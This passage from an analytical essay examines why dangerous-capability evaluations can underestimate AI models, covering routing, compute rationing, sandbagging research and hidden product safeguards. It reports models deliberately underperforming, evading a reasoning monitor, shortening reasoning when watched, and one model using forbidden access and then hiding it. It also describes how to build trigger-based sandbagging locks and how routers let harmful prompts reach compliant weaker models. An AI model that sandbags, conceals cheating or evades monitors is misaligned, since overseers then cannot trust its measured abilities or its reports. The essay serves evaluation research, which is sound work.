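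If the words "basic" and "trivial" had simply made the questions seem easier, the models should have used fewer tokens. GPT-4o used 17% fewer with "basic" but almost as many as usual with "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used 35% more with "basic" and 49% more with "trivial". Accuracy didn't rise with token use either. GPT-4o was most accurate with its shortest answers, while Flash Lite wrote more and was less accurate.

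However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of apparent difficulty, because both openings also call for an answer without extra text and one of them insults the model. Even the neutral opening encourages brevity by requesting a single letter. Kumar and Dobariya switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning and told every model to show its steps. Of the models tested, GPT-5-nano is probably the best guide to how reasoning models behave. Across all seven openings, its token use varied by 13% and its accuracy by 0.8 points. This suggests that tone has little effect on questions a model usually gets right, but it is weak evidence about hard tasks.

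Liu and colleagues tested difficulty labels more directly, but put them at the start of the model's own answer. The answer began either by calling the question simple and proposing to think quickly, or by calling it difficult and proposing to think thoroughly. These openings shortened reasoning much more than a reminder in the prompt to think quickly if the question seemed easy, and a chat user normally controls only the prompt. Each label came with an instruction about how much to think, so the effect of the label alone is again unknown.

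### The same problem in different surroundings

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can reason less about the same problem when the surrounding context changes. The paper presents each problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a chat, or together with another problem in one message. The table shows reasoning tokens and accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

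| Model | Problem alone | After irrelevant text | Second question in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 tokens, 78.3% | 3,711 tokens, 57.6% | 4,476 tokens, 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 tokens, 89.6% | 10,922 tokens, 89.6% | 3,334 tokens, 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 tokens, 85.1% | 6,939 tokens, 82.1% | 4,722 tokens, 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 tokens, 81.6% | 7,619 tokens, 78.0% | 4,669 tokens, 73.2% |
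| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 tokens, 84.1% | 2,047 tokens, 82.6% | 1,353 tokens, 78.5% |

Similar cuts in reasoning had very different effects on accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on a problem when it was the second question in a chat, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens when the problem followed irrelevant text, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. A large drop in tokens therefore isn't enough to show that a test has missed something, so the evaluator also has to measure success.

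Rodionov and colleagues also showed that the text around a problem affects when a model stops reasoning. They took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time when given the problem alone, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. The earlier reasoning was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the added text. Most of the lost reasoning was checking that the model would otherwise have done after reaching its first answer.

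Shorter reasoning is probably not the only cause of the lower accuracy. When the researchers forced additional checks, those checks worked less well with irrelevant text present. The researchers also ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the irrelevant text, and accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. This fits the finding that reasoning length matters little on problems a model finds easy.

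The models did not appear to mistake the problems for easier ones. In their reasoning, they typically treated the added text as irrelevant and continued with the problem. The experiment therefore shows that how much compute a model uses can depend on things unrelated to difficulty, but it does not show that a casual paraphrase has the same effect.

An evaluator who asks all the test questions in one chat may get less reasoning on the later ones. Combining questions in one message is worse. When Rodionov and colleagues put two olympiad problems together, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points in all five models. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this, but a long agent task still builds up its own history.

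### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 prompts that look easy and that most people can answer, but that models sometimes get wrong. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The team kept an original question only if at least one of five reference models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

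The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

Requiring four correct answers instead of one would produce a drop of about this size even if wording had no effect. If a model answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 89% of the time, or 85% if its accuracy on each prompt is 96%. Occasional random mistakes could therefore explain most of the fall to 86%, even if the models aren't especially sensitive to the changes between variants.

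Too little reasoning also probably doesn't explain most of the errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Some of the text errors may come from models treating a question as too simple to check, but the results don't establish this because they measure consistency and the variants change more than the wording.

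The results still show that evaluators need to test several versions of a dangerous task and run each one several times, because a single failure on one version might be an occasional mistake.

### How routers respond to a request

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) examine routers that learn from people's preferences in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*. Their main example, RouteLLM, learned from 80,000 comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers, along with 120,000 synthetic examples. For each request q, it predicts the probability that the stronger model's answer would win. The operator sets a threshold α, and the router follows the rule

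use the strong model if P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α, and otherwise use the weak model.

Raising α saves money by sending fewer requests to the strong model. If α is 0.6, a rewording that lowers the predicted win rate from 0.65 to 0.55 changes which model answers, but one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.65 does not. Wording can therefore have a large effect on requests near the threshold and no effect on others. The predicted win rate isn't quite a measure of difficulty, because people may prefer the stronger model's answer to an easy question for its style.

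Kassem and colleagues recorded how often routers chose the strong model for various kinds of request. These included simple math and coding questions, which the weak model could answer about as well as the strong one, and harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark.

| Router | Simple math | Easy coding problems | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 99.8% | 4% |
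| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 70% | 24% | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64% | 7% | 10% |

Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful prompts to the weaker model. Kassem and colleagues conclude that routers often respond to the category of a request instead of its difficulty. The first three routers sent nearly all simple math and coding questions to the stronger model, so they would probably send it a hacking task that reads like programming, even if the task looked easy. A dangerous biology question in ordinary prose might be more likely to go to the weaker model.

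Refusals complicate the effect on a capability test. In Kassem and colleagues' main safety experiment, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused all of them when they included no attempt to get around its safeguards. An evaluator testing the whole system would mostly have seen the weak model's answers, which reveal little about what the strong model could do. An adversary who reached the strong model would have had to get past its refusals.

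These routers and models are from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment compared different requests, not different wordings of one request. Other research has found that users can steer routers through the text they submit. OpenAI designed its GPT-5 router to respond to explicit requests to think hard, so wording can change how much compute a request gets in some products. It is less clear how much effect an ordinary paraphrase has.

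### From less reasoning to failure on a dangerous task

None of these experiments measured whether getting less compute makes a model fail more often at a reworded dangerous task. Kassem and colleagues used harmful prompts, but they recorded which model answered and whether it complied, not whether its help would have worked.

The effect on hacking can be roughly estimated from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, where doubling the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points to success in a typical example. At that rate, a 74% cut, the largest average that Rodionov and colleagues observed, would lower success by about 10 points, since it is nearly two halvings. The 13% difference between openings that Kumar and Dobariya measured in GPT-5-nano would change success by about one point. An evaluator would hardly notice if wording had effects like those of tone, but effects as large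 as those a request's surroundings sometimes have could matter a good deal for a model near a safety threshold.

The estimate assumes that a cut in reasoning has the same effect as an equal cut in the total budget. An agent can partly make up for thinking less at each step by taking more steps and learning from its errors. It could also lose more than estimated if it decides after a brief look that the job is finished. Biology has no comparable measurement of how success changes with compute, so even this rough estimate isn't possible there.

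### The missing experiment

In the most useful experiment, evaluators would write a casual and a technical version of each dangerous task, with the same facts in both, and give each version to a model at two levels of effort. Separate testers could check that the versions match by listing all the information in each about the task.

Each version would run at the product's default effort and at a fixed maximum, with the same tools, time limits and total budget. Each attempt would begin in a new conversation. The evaluators would record four things:

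- the number of reasoning tokens and total tokens
- which model answered
- whether the model refused or a safety classifier intervened
- whether the attempt succeeded

Refusals need separate treatment because technical wording might trigger safeguards more often. A developer or public institute could avoid most of this problem by testing a version of the system without safeguards.

Let C and T be the success rates for the casual and technical wordings, with d for default effort and m for maximum. The part of the wording effect that disappears at maximum effort is

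R = (T_d − C_d) − (T_m − C_m).

For example, suppose the technical version succeeds 45% of the time at default effort and the casual version 25%, while at maximum effort the rates are 62% and 58%. The gap is 20 percentage points at default effort and 4 at maximum effort, so R is 16 percentage points. If the casual version also got far fewer tokens at default effort, or went to a weaker model more often, rationing would be the most likely explanation.

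The token counts are essential because similar success rates can have different causes.

| Compute for the casual version | Success at default effort | Success at maximum effort | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower at default, equal at maximum | Casual version lower | Equal | Rationing hides ability, and maximum effort reveals it |
| Lower at both settings | Casual version lower | Casual version still lower | Rationing may continue at maximum effort |
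| Equal at both settings | Casual version lower | Casual version lower by a similar amount | The wording affects success in another way |
| Lower at default, equal at maximum | Equal | Equal | The system saves compute without hiding ability |

The second pattern could occur if the effort setting multiplies a low starting amount. R could then be close to zero even though rationing causes the whole difference. To check for this, the evaluators would also need to prompt the model to continue the casual attempts until they have used as many tokens as the technical ones. If the success rates then become equal, the shortage of compute caused the difference.

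The best tasks are ones the model solves only some of the time at maximum effort, with either wording. If it solves all of them, any wording effect disappears at that effort level, whatever its cause. A third version of the request could keep the technical wording but add a sentence calling the task easy, without asking for a short answer. This would test apparent difficulty separately from casual style.

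Running 100 tasks ten times at each combination of two wordings and two effort levels would take 4,000 attempts. If success rates are around 40%, the margin of error on R would be about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if wording affects some tasks much more than others. At about $10 per attempt, the average in the UK institute's cyber experiment, the test would cost about $40,000, though attempts at maximum effort would probably cost more. Academic researchers could first run the same design on harmless programming tasks to learn whether ordinary rewording changes compute enough to justify running it on dangerous ones.

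## What experiments with deliberately hidden abilities teach about elicitation

A model that gives a short, wrong answer to a dangerous task may have reasoned too little, or it may be sandbagging, which means failing the test on purpose. The term also covers cases where a developer trains a model to fail.

Researchers build models with a hidden ability and measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers. They built these models to study sandbagging, so applying each result to rationing requires a separate argument.

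### Telling rationing from sandbagging

A model that rations compute stops working before it finds the answer. Higher effort should usually help, and the model should also stop early on harmless tasks that look equally easy. A sandbagging model, by contrast, may find the answer and withhold it. Higher effort then improves the answer it withholds, and its failures should cluster on tasks where a high score has consequences that the model or its developer wants to avoid.

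If success rises with effort, the model was probably short of compute. If success stays flat, the model may be sandbagging or may lack the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that it is difficult to distinguish sandbagging from inability by a model's actions alone.

Counting reasoning tokens is of limited help in telling whether a model underestimated a task's difficulty. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read the reasoning. Some successful runs at the highest effort levels contained no written reasoning. A short trace at maximum effort can therefore come from a model that judged the difficulty correctly but is avoiding scrutiny.

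### Password-locked models

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that prompting or fine-tuning could make models do worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance, according to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026).

The same year, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created models whose hidden ability they could measure exactly. They trained a strong model on two kinds of examples:

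- a problem alone, with an answer from a weak model
- the same kind of problem with a password around it, and an answer from a strong model

After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters performed like one with 1 billion unless the password was present. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

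Fine-tuning on correct examples worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. When trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password. An evaluator who can't find experts to write good demonstrations of a dangerous task could have the same problem.

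Whether a demonstration would also fix rationing probably depends on what it contains. A long, careful solution to an easy-looking problem could teach a model to keep working on such problems, while a final answer alone could teach it to skip the reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues used models without a separate reasoning phase, so their results can't show whether this is true.

To make some abilities harder to recover, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used circuit-broken models as well as password-locked ones in *The Elicitation Game*. Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts the internal processing behind an ability. As Soopal and colleagues describe the results, some of the locks could be removed only by fine-tuning. This is probably because a prompt can only bring out behavior that the model's current weights still support, while fine-tuning can change the weights that maintain the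 lock. Rationing involves no such lock, so changing the wording or the effort setting should be more useful against it than against a robust lock.

### Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success

Evaluators can use reinforcement learning when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can check answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

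A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts will have at least one success in 34% of groups of eight. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, that falls to 0.08% of groups. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this effect when they used reinforcement learning to recover abilities they had hidden. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on math, where the locked model was imitating a small model that almost never found a solution.

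In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist reinforcement learning by avoiding successful attempts. One version of Qwen3-14B wrote working but subtly incorrect code whenever a task imported Inspect, AISI's software for safety tests. It passed about 65% of test cases without that import and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning barely improved the strongly locked version on tasks with the import. Fine-tuning on correct solutions restored its full performance in about 100 steps.

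Whether reinforcement learning can recover a hidden ability may depend more on how a model fails than on how reliably it fails. On multiple-choice biology questions, Jang and colleagues trained one model to choose wrong answers and another to choose the shortest answer. Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50%, but the second model's accuracy stayed flat, even though it followed its rule less reliably. A model that always picks the shortest option gives the same answer every time it sees a question, so there is no better attempt to reinforce.

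A model that rations compute usually still succeeds on some attempts. If its longer attempts succeed more often, reinforcement learning should teach it to reason for longer, unless the reward also penalizes tokens. But if a task is so hard that short reasoning never solves it, training has no successes to reinforce. Reinforcement learning could then fail to bring out the ability, as it does with a locked model, even without any intent to hide it. Raising the effort setting before training would make a first success more likely.

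*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that demonstrations and reinforcement learning together reliably recovered hidden abilities in math, science and competitive coding, even when the supervision was too weak to fully verify the answers. However, the tasks were short and single-step, and the method depends on the model not being able to tell training from deployment, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*.

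### An auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI with the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could identify such models without being told. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify them. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models.

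| Model | What the red team had built | Blue team's estimate that it sandbagged, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

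The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing by coin toss would average 2.5. The game can't give a general detection rate because it had only five models and one blue team. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confidence.

Yew was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made it look larger, so the blue team expected more from it and became suspicious when, for example, it kept repeating commands that had already failed. An evaluator looking for rationing could likewise wrongly suspect a model that gives up early because it can't do the task.

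Prompting misled the blue team more than it helped. Oak's score on hacking tasks rose by 8 percentage points with a different prompt, but other prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, raised honest models' scores by as much or more. Such gains make sandbagging harder to detect, but whatever their cause, they help measure what an adversary could obtain, because the adversary can use the same prompts.

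The most successful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task from the test. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden performance. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 from the password. Fine-tuning must therefore have done more than remove the lock, so the gain overstated how much Oak had been hiding. Fine-tuning also raised the score of an honest model, Baobab, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions.

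Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune models on tasks like those in the test. Fine-tuning should also recover some ability lost to ordinary causes, possibly including rationing. The resulting score is a reasonable estimate of what an adversary who can fine-tune the model could get it to do, but it could be too high for someone who can only send it messages.

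Adding random noise to a model's weights was less useful. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models (2024)* found that noise often raised sandbagging models' scores before lowering them. In the auditing game, the best noise level raised scores by an average of about 9% when models were sandbagging and 4% when they weren't, but the difference was inconsistent. Noise might disrupt a habit of stopping early, but it could also damage the long chains of reasoning that a hard task needs. Raising the effort setting is a much simpler way to test for rationing.

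### Demonstrations have to match the test

Fine-tuning can fail to recover a hidden ability when the training examples lack whatever triggers the underperformance. Soopal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to fail math problems when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. The first version scored 54% without the marker and 2% with it. They later fine-tuned a retrained version on 50 correct solutions without the marker, and its accuracy on marked problems fell from 4% to 1%.

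Jang and colleagues had more success with a model that underperformed on biology questions labeled as an evaluation. They put the label on half of their training examples, and ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy on labeled questions from 80% to 98%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of examples. But in the auditing game, fine-tuning Oak on general reasoning or ordinary programming tasks did not raise its hacking score, which also suggests that it matters how closely the training examples match the test.

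Rationing could have a similar trigger. If a model reasons too little about casually worded dangerous tasks, fine-tuning it only on detailed technical specifications may not remove that habit. The training set should also include casually worded tasks, with solutions that are as long as the tasks require.

Fine-tuning a reasoning model can also change how it reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of reasoning. Something like this seems to have happened when Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on another model's reasoning to create the coding lock. Its score on grade-school math fell, probably because of the reasoning style it picked up. If fine-tuning shortens the reasoning, it could remove deliberate underperformance while making rationing worse.

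Fine-tuning might also interfere with the effort setting. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes fine-tuning that stopped models from obeying a system prompt that told them to sandbag. It worked by weakening their ability to follow system prompts in general. OpenAI's gpt-oss models take their effort level from the system prompt, so similar training might make them respond less to a request for high effort. An evaluator should therefore compare reasoning length at each effort level before and after fine-tuning.

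### What artificial locks leave out

Artificially locked models are probably easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule added late in training, while whether a model shows a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They add that their locked models had been trained specifically to do the task well with the password, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked through fine-tuning.

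Failure to recover a locked model's hidden ability is a serious warning about an elicitation method, but a method that passes this test may still fail on a real model. The experiments also can't show how often gaps between measured and actual ability arise naturally, because the researchers created every gap they studied.

The biggest limitation of these experiments as evidence about rationing is that the locks don't work through compute. A locked model changes its behavior when it detects a password or label, while a model that rations compute adjusts by degrees to how hard a task seems. A closer analogue would be a model trained to reason briefly about casually worded tasks and at full length about technically worded ones. Its success on the technical versions would show what it could do, and researchers could measure how much of the shortfall on the casual versions higher effort, prompting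 and fine-tuning each recover.

### GPT-6 Astra can underperform without detection

Recent frontier models can sandbag without special training. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor flagged nearly all the questions that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

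OpenAI told Astra to underperform, so these results show that it can do so but not whether it tends to. They still make a low score harder to explain. The 16-point drop is smaller than the one gpt-oss-120b showed on science questions when irrelevant text came before them and its reasoning became much shorter. Evaluators therefore can't identify the cause of a shortfall from its size, and with a model like Astra, they may not be able to identify it from the written reasoning either.

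Another result in the system card makes rationing less of a concern. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve half of the math competition problems that would take a person 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, the performance of a model like Astra should drop less than that of its predecessors when it gets too little compute, at least on problems of this length.

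There is little evidence that models sandbag without being told to. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and found one case of related behavior, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model had found the correct answers through access it wasn't supposed to have, then submitted a less accurate result because a nearly perfect one would look suspicious. It was trying to hide cheating, not to look less capable, but thinking about who might review the result still lowered its measured accuracy.

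### Test awareness rises with effort

A model has to suspect that it is being tested before it can sandbag selectively. According to the Astra system card, Apollo Research found this suspicion in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at max effort. The rate for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort was 27.7%. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, so the rates in capability tests could be quite different.

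The rate may have risen from extra-high to max because longer traces give Astra more places to mention a test, not because it became more suspicious. If each stretch of reasoning had the same chance of containing such a remark, a third more reasoning would be enough to raise the rate from 41.1% to 50.6%.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment (2026)* compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models on 240 prompts. The reasoning versions recognized tests more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. But the versions also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of extra reasoning.

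Awareness of being tested lowers a model's score only if the model has a reason to do badly. *Propensities Please (2026)* describes an experiment that gives it one: the model is told that it has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more correct answers will be trained to remove the capability. A model that believes this and wants to keep the capability should fail the next question. If it suspects that the threat is false, it should answer as well as it can, so awareness can also prevent a low score.

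A simple model shows how more reasoning could lower a score. Let f be the success rate when the model tries, a the share of attempts in which it recognizes the test, and s the share of those in which it deliberately fails. If recognizing the test is unrelated to the difficulty of the task, the measured success rate is

f(1 − as).

Suppose that moving from extra-high to max effort raises f from 60% to 64%, and that Apollo's rates of awareness also apply to this test. The measured score would fall only if the model deliberately failed more than about 52% of attempts where it recognized the test. If f had already leveled off, deliberate failure at any constant rate would lower the score. A small drop at max effort could therefore come from sandbagging, but if the model shows no other signs of it, the time limits and random variation that affect ordinary tests are more likely explanations.

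Detailed technical wording may lead a model to use more compute, but it may also make the model more likely to suspect a test. The reasoning models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* cited an "unusually structured specification" as a sign of a test. A casual request might arouse less suspicion but also get less compute. Evaluators could use realistic, casual requests and set high effort through the API. But if high effort itself makes models more suspicious, evaluators would still need to compare scores at several effort levels.

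## What deployed products show about hidden changes in compute

Companies sometimes change how much compute a product uses, or which model answers, without users noticing. Since August 2025, several such changes at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a model look less capable than it was. These incidents are weaker evidence than experiments, because hardly anyone ran the same tasks before and after. But they show how easily an outside evaluator could have mistaken a change in the product for a limit of the model.

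### A router that stopped working

ChatGPT's router broke down around the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on August 8, 2025, that the "autoswitcher" had failed for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some requests that should have gone to the reasoning model never reached it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users shared examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in math and geography.

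Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. An evaluator who believed this and tested dangerous tasks in ChatGPT could have measured the fast model and published the result as GPT-5's. A developer who called the reasoning model directly would have avoided the problem.

The breakdown doesn't show that a working router underestimates dangerous tasks, and Altman gave no figures for how many requests it affected. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, has more relevant evidence. According to thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he found that GPT-5 treated one request as easy about two-thirds of the time. If each new conversation is an independent draw, there is a 30% chance that three attempts would all be treated as easy, but only about a 2% chance that ten would. An evaluator who tries once would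 therefore probably miss the stronger model that an adversary would probably reach by retrying.

This is one person's observation of one request, and OpenAI was already adjusting its routing. Altman also promised to show users which model was answering.

### A lower default in Claude Code

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that medium effort had done only slightly worse in internal tests and was much faster on most tasks. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made the same case on Hacker News (as bcherny).

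Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Until then, most users had stayed on medium despite notices telling them they could change it. But Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop version or Cowork, a related product, couldn't change the default.

An evaluator who ran Claude Code with its default settings in late February and again in late March could have concluded that Opus 4.6 had got worse. The API was unaffected, so an evaluator who used it and set the effort explicitly would have found no such change.

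Two other changes make it hard to say how much of the damage came from lower effort:

- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, an added instruction to write less hurt coding quality. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The complaints began in early March, so neither of these can explain the first ones. Lower effort is a likely cause, but Anthropic has not published scores from before and after that change.

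Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and finding the bug took more than a week. An outside evaluator without access to the code would probably have taken longer.

### Failures with no reasoning

Changing a default lowers effort on every request, but another complaint about Claude Code is closer to rationing by apparent difficulty. Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had requested high effort every time. On some turns, the model had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. In a second comment, Cherny reported that the model had done no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He thought adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to the turns with invented facts.

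A model may have to look up a version number, even though the question seems simple. If it answers without reasoning first, it may skip the lookup and invent an answer. An evaluator who saw only the effort setting could have mistaken the invented answers for the best the model could do.

The transcripts are still weak evidence that too little reasoning caused the errors. A user chose those sessions because they went wrong, and the model may have skipped reasoning on many other turns without making mistakes. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking as a temporary fix. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's later account of the quality problems does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

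### When another model finishes the task

Claude Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8 can also make Fable 5 look weaker, for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, estimates the effect. Anthropic's June 2026 system card compares all three models on TerminalBench 2.1 at high effort.

| Model | Score | What happened to flagged attempts |
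|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | The model continued |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | Opus 4.8 did all the work |

An evaluator who didn't know about the fallbacks would conclude that the new model was only 1.6 percentage points better than the old one, when the real difference was 5.3 points.

Fable 5 lost 3.7 points, more than the fallback rate alone would explain. If the flagged attempts were typical, using Opus 4.8 on 20.9% of attempts would lower the score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3). If the fallbacks caused the whole loss, success on the flagged attempts fell by about 18 points. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on tasks that resemble hacking, or it may struggle to take over a half-finished job. Chance could also contribute, since 3.7 points is only about 16 of the 445 attempts in a full run.

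How the evaluator scores a blocked request can matter even more. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives two scores for Fable 5 from the testing company Vals AI: 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The difference consists of blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set.

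The higher score is close to Mythos 5's only because Opus 4.8 is also good at these questions. On a dangerous task that only the newer model could do, the fallback would hide the ability completely.

Whether an evaluator notices a fallback depends on how they use the model. By default, the API refuses a flagged request, which is easy to notice. Claude Code switches the task to Opus 4.8 and records the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, these switches affected about 35% of tasks, and the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

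OpenAI has also rerouted requests. In February 2026, a user of its coding agent, Codex, noticed slower and different responses. The user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log listed GPT-5.2, according to the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The user suspected that OpenAI's cybersecurity checks were the cause but couldn't confirm it. According to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was rerouting users whose activity triggered these checks and said it planned to add notifications. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead displays a message about additional safety checks and offers a retry with a faster, less capable model.

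### Did Fable 5 get worse in July?

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when the US government placed export controls on it, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier and warns that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Within days, Fable 5's score on BridgeBench, a debugging benchmark, had reportedly fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, attributes most of the fall to the classifier. Only three of the twelve tasks reached Fable 5, and the benchmark scored the others as zero. Saxton took these figures from a report by the news site Decrypt.

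The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If all twelve tasks counted equally, three perfect scores would give 25.0, not the reported 25.9. The tasks may have had different weights, or some detail may be wrong. Even if Saxton's explanation is broadly right, three tasks are far too few to show whether the model itself had changed.

Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, provides better evidence in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It compared the June and July releases on software engineering and professional-services work.

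| Type of task | June | July | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building software integrations | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Debugging from production data | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Professional-services work | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The drop is mostly limited to debugging, where Anthropic had warned of more false alarms. On professional-services work, Fable 5 used about 6% fewer tokens with almost no loss in score. If Anthropic had weakened the model generally or sharply cut its compute, that score would probably have dropped too.

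If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the debugging tasks as it did on the software benchmark overall, where it scored 45.3%, the classifier would have had to send it roughly four-fifths of those tasks to cause the whole drop. Mercor suggests that the July release struggles with diagnosis, but we would need a count of fallbacks to tell whether Fable 5 struggled with these tasks or never worked on them.

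### Limits that users could not see

For a short time, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that was deliberately hidden from users. The original system card described limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Unlike the other safeguards, these limits would not hand the request to another model or notify the user. According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective by modifying prompts, altering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning.

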